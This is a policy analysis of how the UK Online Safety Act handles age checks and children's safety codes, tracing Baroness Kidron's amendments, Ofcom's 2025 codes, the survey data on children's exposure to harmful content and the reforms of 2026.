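The rules on pornography owe at least as much to others as to Kidron. Parliament had already legislated for age checks in Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, but governments never brought it into force. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, had campaigned on the subject for a decade, and Lord Bethell led much of the work on this Bill. Kidron paid tribute to both on 10 July 2023, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In February 2023, 43 Conservative backbench MPs had also written to the Secretary of State to demand tougher checks.

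The government responded by requiring age checks to be "highly effective at correctly determining whether or not a particular user is a child". Amendment 210 applied this test to pornography publishers in what is now section 81, which also requires them to keep a written record of the methods they use and how they considered privacy. Amendment 38, which Kidron signed, applied the test to user-to-user services. Under section 12, these services must use such checks to keep children from any primary priority content they identify. This category covers pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

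Under a large exemption, a service does not have to check ages for a given kind of primary priority content if its terms ban that content for all users. Kidron wanted an assurance that the exemption would apply only where a company routinely enforced its ban. She feared that a company could otherwise ignore the children on its service on the grounds that its rules banned the harmful material. Lord Parkinson replied that such services would be expected to rely on moderation and user reports, and that Ofcom could still recommend age checks for them in its codes.

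The wording of section 12 of the Act does not settle Kidron's worry. The exemption depends on whether a company's terms of service ban the material for all users, not on how well the company enforces the ban. A company that enforced its ban poorly would still breach its general duty to keep the material from children. But Ofcom would have to prove that the company's systems were inadequate, whereas it can see at once that a site allowing pornography has no age check.

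Amendment 124, on Ofcom's codes, became paragraph 12 of Schedule 4, which sets out principles that Ofcom must consider when it recommends age checks. The checks should be effective, easy to use, fair to different groups and able to work with one another, with stronger methods for greater risks. Ofcom must also balance protecting children against users' freedom of expression, and consider the standards in the Age Appropriate Design Code.

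| | April 2023 package | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Proof of age "beyond reasonable doubt" | A "highly effective" check, with an exemption for user-to-user services that ban it |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorder material | A check proportionate to the risk | The same "highly effective" check, with the same exemption |
| Other risks | Minimum standards binding on every age check | Principles that Ofcom must consider |
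| Reuse of age-check data | Forbidden | No specific ban; data protection law applies |
| Start date | Within 12 months of the Act | January 2025 for pornography publishers, July 2025 for user-to-user services |

The package would probably have ruled out judging age from a face, at least for pornography, because an estimate leaves some doubt, but the Act allows it. The government went further than the package on material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Kidron did not get a set of standards, covering all age checks, that companies themselves had to follow.

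### Privacy, adults and the exclusion of children

Kidron's amendments 125 and 217 tried to fill part of that gap. They would have added to Ofcom's principles a requirement that companies store age-check data securely, delete it as soon as possible and use it for nothing else. She did not expect the minister to accept them as drafted, but asked for wording to the same effect, arguing that people too often treated privacy and safety as opposites. Clement-Jones called amendment 125 crucial, and he thought suspicion about privacy had done much to damage the 2017 scheme.

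Parkinson refused both amendments, pointing to data protection law and the Bill's existing privacy duties. He said courts would assume that extra wording was meant to do something different. The amendments also implied that a company could never use data for more than one purpose, which is not the law. Clement-Jones was unconvinced and asked for the legal references in writing. Neither amendment became part of the Act.

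Baroness Fox and Lord Moylan, a Conservative, proposed a more demanding amendment, 184. Before issuing guidance, Ofcom would have had to examine whether internet providers, devices or individual websites should check age, and Parliament would then have had to approve the guidance. Kidron thought the detail belonged in Ofcom's codes but that the amendment addressed a real omission. The government instead offered a later review under amendment 271, which required Ofcom to report on how well age assurance worked, including its cost and its effect on privacy. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, has continued to argue that the firms carrying out age checks need specific privacy and security rules.

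Lord Allan, one of the critics, said that more than 85% of internet users are adults and that all of them would have to pass the new age checks. He did not want the checks to become another version of the cookie banner. He proposed a certificate on a person's device that would confirm they were over 18 and reveal nothing else. He thought only companies such as Google and Apple could provide certificates for 50 million adults, and warned that they might not want to do so for pornography sites. Clement-Jones preferred independent firms such as Yoti.

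Allan also expected services with few young users to consider excluding them, as Kidron had feared. She replied that low-risk services could use much lighter checks. The April package had included a principle against needlessly restricting children's access, but the closest equivalent in paragraph 12 is a general reference to freedom of expression.

### Age checks since July 2025

At the hearing on 3 November 2026, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties took effect. Age checks are only one of those duties, so the finding does not show that the checks failed to keep children off pornography sites. Sir Jeremy Wright suggested that harms might be multiplying as fast as companies dealt with them. Woods said that enforcement was only just beginning,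 but that Ofcom had concentrated on age checks and content removal because the Act named them. If so, Ofcom put much of its early effort into measures that have not yet significantly reduced children's overall exposure.

Some of the checks are also poor. Ofcom found that services were not fully following its guidance. It told them to use a "challenge age", which means asking for more proof from anyone who looks only slightly over 18, and to confirm that the camera shows a live person, not a photograph. They should also repeat checks where appropriate, make them harder to evade and let users appeal. Some users avoid the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. Demand for VPNs jumped in July 2025, though the increase does not show how many of the new users were children. Ministers have decided not to ban VPNs.

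The privacy critics have been at least partly right. Ofcom named data protection as one of the main areas where services had to improve, and said they must explain clearly, especially to children, how they use and delete people's data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a customer service supplier might have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. Kidron's principle of prompt deletion was aimed at this danger, although it would have bound Ofcom and not Discord. Data protection law already limits how long a company can keep such material.

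The burden on adults depends heavily on how their age is checked. Ofcom accepts checks through a credit card, a bank, a mobile network or an email address, as well as identity documents and facial age estimation, so adults don't have to show a passport to every website, as some had feared. Ofcom also accepts that app stores and operating systems could do some of the checking, which is close to what Allan, Fox and Moylan wanted considered. The service remains responsible for whether the check is good enough.

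The government now plans to exclude children on a much larger scale than Allan described. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) sets out a ban on social media for under-16s, which ministers expect to start in spring 2027. Nine in ten parents who responded to the government's consultation supported a ban. Many adults will not need a new check, for instance if their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached. Teenagers' ages will be harder to check. A credit card can help to show that someone is an adult, but it cannot distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, and Ofcom had to begin a new assessment of which methods work at the lower age.

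## What the Act told Ofcom to put in the children's codes, and what followed

Parliament wrote the child safety duties in general terms and left Ofcom to write codes of practice recommending measures to meet them. Ofcom must consult before it drafts a code. It then sends the draft to the Secretary of State, who can require changes only on limited grounds and then lays it before Parliament. Either House can reject the draft within 40 days but cannot amend it.

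A company may depart from a code if it can show that its own measures meet the duty. Few have much reason to, because section 49 of the Act treats a company that takes the measures recommended for a duty as complying with that duty. This "safe harbour" applies even if the code doesn't address a risk the company has found. If a company's risk assessment finds that autoplay is keeping 11-year-olds awake, section 12(2) would normally oblige it to take proportionate steps in response. But if Ofcom recommends nothing on autoplay, the company can take all the measures Ofcom does recommend, leave autoplay on and still count as compliant. The practical value of the September 2023 settlement on design therefore depended heavily on what Ofcom put in its codes.

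### What Kidron and 5Rights asked for

Kidron and 5Rights wanted binding codes that were based on safety by design, respected children's rights under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, matched the Age Appropriate Design Code and had a fixed deadline. They got the deadline and a good deal of wording on design.

Section 12(8) of the Act applies the main child safety duties "across all areas of a service", including the way a company designs and operates it. The subsection lists eight areas in which companies must act if it is proportionate to do so, including content moderation, support for users and the "design of functionalities, algorithms and other features".

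Schedule 4 sets objectives for the codes. Companies should design and operate their services, including algorithms, functionalities and other features, to protect users from harm. They should protect children to a higher standard than adults and take account of children's different needs at different ages. Ofcom's measures must be compatible with pursuing these objectives but do not have to achieve them. Under the same schedule, the measures must also be proportionate, technically feasible and detailed enough for companies to understand what they involve.

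The Act does not mention the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The treaty gives under-18s rights to information, expression, privacy and play as well as to protection, so a reference to it would have given Ofcom a reason to object when a company kept children safe by shutting them out. Kidron had obtained such a reference in the Data Protection Act 2018, which required the Information Commissioner to have regard to children's different needs at different ages and the UK's obligations under the convention when writing the Age Appropriate Design Code. Of these two considerations, Schedule 4 to the Online Safety Act includes only children's different needs at different ages.

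The Act also only partly met the request for consistency with the Design Code. Ofcom must consult the Information Commissioner, and must consider the Design Code's standards when it recommends age checks, but no general rule requires Ofcom's codes to match the Design Code. This matters because the Design Code deals directly with features. Its standards include switching geolocation off by default for children and not nudging them into weakening their privacy settings.

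The Act gave Ofcom 18 months from Royal Assent to submit its first drafts. Ofcom published the children's codes on 24 April 2025, just inside the limit, and they took effect on 25 July.

Lord Moylan objected that Parliament was handing political decisions to a regulator. He had a point, because how much lawful material to keep from a 15-year-old, and how much of adults' privacy to give up to do so, is a political question. Once the Act had passed, Parliament could only accept or reject Ofcom's answer as a whole. Kidron was content to leave detail to Ofcom, but wanted the Act to give it much firmer instructions.

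### The codes Ofcom issued in 2025

The codes contain more than 40 measures. A presentation by Lazarus (2026) sorts them into six groups: governance, age checks, algorithms, content moderation, user reporting, and choice and support for children. Each company must name a person accountable for children's safety. Services that recommend content and pose a medium or high risk of harm should filter harmful material out of children's feeds. Moderators should act quickly when they find such material. On riskier services, children should be able to decline an invitation to a group chat, block or mute other accounts, and turn off comments on their own posts. The riskiest services need "highly effective" age checks.

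Some of these measures change a service's design. The feed measure requires a company to alter its algorithm, which goes further than taking down posts, but the change depends on the kind of content the algorithm handles. The codes contain no measure against infinite scroll or autoplay as such, so a company can follow them and still run an endless feed if it filters the content.

Ofcom had evidently settled on the narrower reading of the Act. A footnote in its *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) describes the child safety duties as duties to protect children "from content that is harmful to them". The Act gives that reading some support. Section 11 requires companies to take account of Ofcom's risk profiles when they assess their services, and defines those profiles as relating to harm presented by content. Kidron's supporters could still rely on the section's separate wording on design.

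### The objections of February 2025

Two months before Ofcom published the final codes, eleven organisations objected to the draft in a briefing for MPs, 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025). The organisations included the NSPCC, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Molly Rose Foundation, which Molly Russell's family set up.

They argued that Ofcom's own register of risks described how many features harm children, while its codes dealt almost entirely with content. They also argued that most of the measures, such as moderation and complaints, would work only after a child was at risk. The briefing named three gaps: livestreaming, posts that disappear after a short time, and recommender systems built for extensive use, including those that suggest children's profiles to adults. The last complaint was partly out of date, because Ofcom's code on illegal content,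 published in December 2024, already told services with a high risk of grooming to keep children out of friend suggestions and hide their locations by default.

The briefing quoted Lord Parkinson's statement of 19 July 2023 that "this is not just a content Bill" as evidence of what Parliament had intended. He had gone on to say that a service's features and functionalities can have a significant impact on the risk of harm. This is good evidence against a code that ignores features, but weaker evidence that Ofcom must treat a feature as harmful in itself, because Parkinson had always accepted that design affects risk and had still opposed Kidron's amendments. The briefing also quoted section 12(8) but omitted its proportionality condition.

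According to its critics, Ofcom's main defence was that it could recommend only measures it had found to be proportionate after assessing their impact, so it could not require companies to mitigate every risk they identified in their own assessments. The critics replied that Ofcom counted costs to companies much more carefully than costs to children, victims and public services. They also said that it wanted a standard of evidence only the companies could meet, since they held the data, and that it gave companies little reason to invent better measures by choosing ones the industry had already tried.

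Schedule 4 supports Ofcom's position more than the briefing acknowledged, since it requires measures to be clear, proportionate and technically feasible. But the critics were right that Ofcom was inconsistent. The draft children's code already contained at least one measure without precise requirements and others based on limited evidence, so Ofcom apparently had some flexibility. Nothing in the schedule obviously prevents Ofcom from including a measure under which companies must address the serious risks they have identified, using methods they choose themselves. Such a measure would have closed much of the gap created by the safe harbour.

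The briefing's other main complaint was that a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old would get the same protection. Ofcom told companies to consider different age groups in their risk assessments, but proposed no measures to give those groups different experiences. Ofcom said it lacked independent evidence that age checks could tell children of different ages apart. The critics warned that a weaker code would let companies reverse changes they had made under the Design Code. The Design Code remains in force, which reduces that risk where a feature relies on personal data.

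Ofcom promised to build on its first codes as it learned more. But its critics thought years of parliamentary scrutiny and consultation had already supplied much of the evidence it needed.

### Children's exposure to harmful content

Ofcom published the first official assessment of the results, its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October. The Act requires such a report at least every three years. To prepare it, Ofcom had asked in its *Call for evidence* (2026) how often children encounter harmful content, what physical or psychological harm follows, and whether the Act's list of harmful content needed changing.

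Ofcom found no significant change over nine months in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. Personalised feeds were a common route to several types of harmful content, but Ofcom did not establish that they explained the lack of change.

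Ofcom had published a more detailed comparison in May, covering only the first four months. It draws on a survey of children across the UK, the Children's Online Safety Tracker. These are the results for 11 to 17-year-olds, who were asked about the previous four weeks:

| | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled any harmful content from a list | 70% | 73% |
| Recalled primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
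| Recalled bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Said they had seen something inappropriate that upset, scared or discomforted them | 29% | 24% |

The last row is the most encouraging, and Ofcom thought it might indicate a reduction in the most egregious material. The overall figures also don't show how individual services changed. The proportion of children naming TikTok as a source of primary priority content rose from 35% to 42%, while the figure for YouTube fell from 32% to 25% and for Facebook from 30% to 23%.

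For Ofcom's *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, researchers interviewed 3,387 children aged 8 to 17, whom they reached through parents on online panels. They put the questions about harmful content to 1,652 of them, all of secondary school age. With samples of this size, a change in a result near 70% is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 3.5 percentage points, so the rise from 70% to 73% could be due to chance. The survey also relies on memory, and it has no comparison group of children whom the Act does not protect, so it cannot show what would have happened without the duties.

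A more serious limitation for Kidron's purposes is that both the May figures and the October finding count how many children saw harmful content, not how much each child saw. A girl whose feed showed her fifty videos about self-harm in one month and one in a later month would count the same both times. Cumulative exposure like Molly Russell's could therefore fall or rise steeply without changing the headline figure.

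These figures exclude harm that does not come from content. Other research in the May report found that children aged 15 to 17 spent an average of 6 hours 20 minutes a day online, and those aged 8 to 14 spent 3 hours 36 minutes. Thirty-seven per cent of 8 to 17-year-olds thought their screen time was too high. Children who stayed online longer than they meant to, and their parents, mentioned infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks, which reward a user for returning every day. Kidron had wanted the law to take this sort of evidence into account, though it does not prove that those features harmed the children.

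Ofcom's October recommendations dealt only with content. It proposed adding two kinds to the Act's priority category: material that stigmatises body types and material that promotes depression. The law firm Pinsent Masons had noted beforehand that Ofcom thought it might be too soon for significant changes. The practical effect would be modest, because companies must already protect children at risk from other harmful content they identify. Priority status would make every covered company assess these two kinds separately, and might bring the law closer to covering the stream of thin bodies in Lord Russell's example.

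Baker (2026), of the Open Rights Group, objected to a definition that includes content romanticising "despair", and worried about its effect on art and literature. He mistakenly called the new category an offence, but his worry is reasonable, because a cautious company could easily remove a sad poem along with the material Ofcom intends to cover.

### Why so little had changed

On 3 November 2026 four people who had shaped the Act appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee: Jeremy Wright, Lorna Woods, Kidron and Damian Collins, who had chaired the Joint Committee on the draft Bill. The chair asked whether the Act could still achieve its aims or needed fundamental reform.

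Wright defended the Act's structure. He suggested that harms were multiplying as fast as companies dealt with them, and said the Act allowed for more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. His first explanation does not fit the May survey especially well. The survey's comparison left out the kinds of content that researchers had added in the second round, so new categories of harm could not have kept the figure up, although more material of the old kinds could have.

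Woods thought Ofcom had concentrated on what the Act named, and suggested that "maybe the regulator was at sea". The text of the Act supports her, except that section 12(8) does name the design of algorithms and features, though only as an area in which companies should act. The Act says when a company must use age checks and how well they must work, and it requires companies to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Parliament gave Ofcom no comparable instruction about addictive features. Kidron's rejected amendments 36 and 37A would have added a duty, but a general one, which Ofcom might also have interpreted cautiously.

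Collins blamed Ofcom's interpretation of the law. Ofcom had told the committee in writing that companies had no obligation to look for illegal content proactively. Collins replied that section 10 requires them to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, which they can hardly do by waiting for complaints. He contrasted this with Canada's new online safety legislation, which expressly rules out such an obligation. The word "prevent" supports his reading, but the section requires only proportionate measures, and how much searching is proportionate is open to argument.

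Kidron's charity had made a similar case in the February 2025 briefing, which accused Ofcom of reading the Act too narrowly and setting a low baseline for companies. That criticism explains the lack of action on compulsive use better than it explains children's continuing exposure to harmful content. Feeds are the main route to such content and the codes cover them, so the immediate problem there looks more like compliance than a missing measure. In May 2026, according to STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*, Ofcom complained that TikTok and YouTube had not committed to significant changes to their feeds. Both companies said their feeds were already safe for children.

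Woods also warned against judging the regime too early, since the codes had arrived late. Enforcement takes time. Ofcom opened an investigation into the age checks of one company, Sun Social Media, in November 2025 and was still updating it a year later. Ofcom has had quicker results with small, risky sites, some of which have blocked UK users or introduced age checks. Woods opposed replacing the Act with something entirely new, because companies would have less reason to comply with the existing rules.

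### Additional measures and new powers

Ofcom began to fill some of the gaps in June 2025, when it consulted on a package of additional measures for the codes that became its *Online Safety* (2025). One proposal would stop viewers from commenting on children's livestreams, recording them or sending gifts to the children. The February briefing had listed livestreaming as a gap, and 5Rights and its allies had asked Ofcom to make its next code on illegal content "substantially more robust".

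On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules on child sexual abuse material. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* attributes the change to the growing prevalence of this material, which AI has made possible. The new rules partly address the briefing's complaint that Ofcom had left out proactive methods already in use. They do not settle Kidron's dispute about design, because the material is illegal regardless of which feature brings it to a user.

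Parliament also amended the Act twice in 2026. The Crime and Policing Act gave ministers the power over AI chatbots that Kidron had criticised as too vague and too slow. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that keep children below a chosen age off particular online services or limit the features they can use.

The power over features is close to what Kidron and 5Rights had sought since 2021. Ministers can restrict infinite scroll without first showing that a child saw harmful content. But ministers decide whether to use the power, whereas Kidron's 2023 amendments would have required companies to deal with harmful features as they appeared.

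The power to exclude children is harder to reconcile with Kidron's earlier warnings about companies shutting them out. A ban for under-16s also sets a single age limit, while 5Rights asked in its briefing for protections suited to several stages of childhood. Children who join a social network at 16 will still see whatever feed its designers have built.
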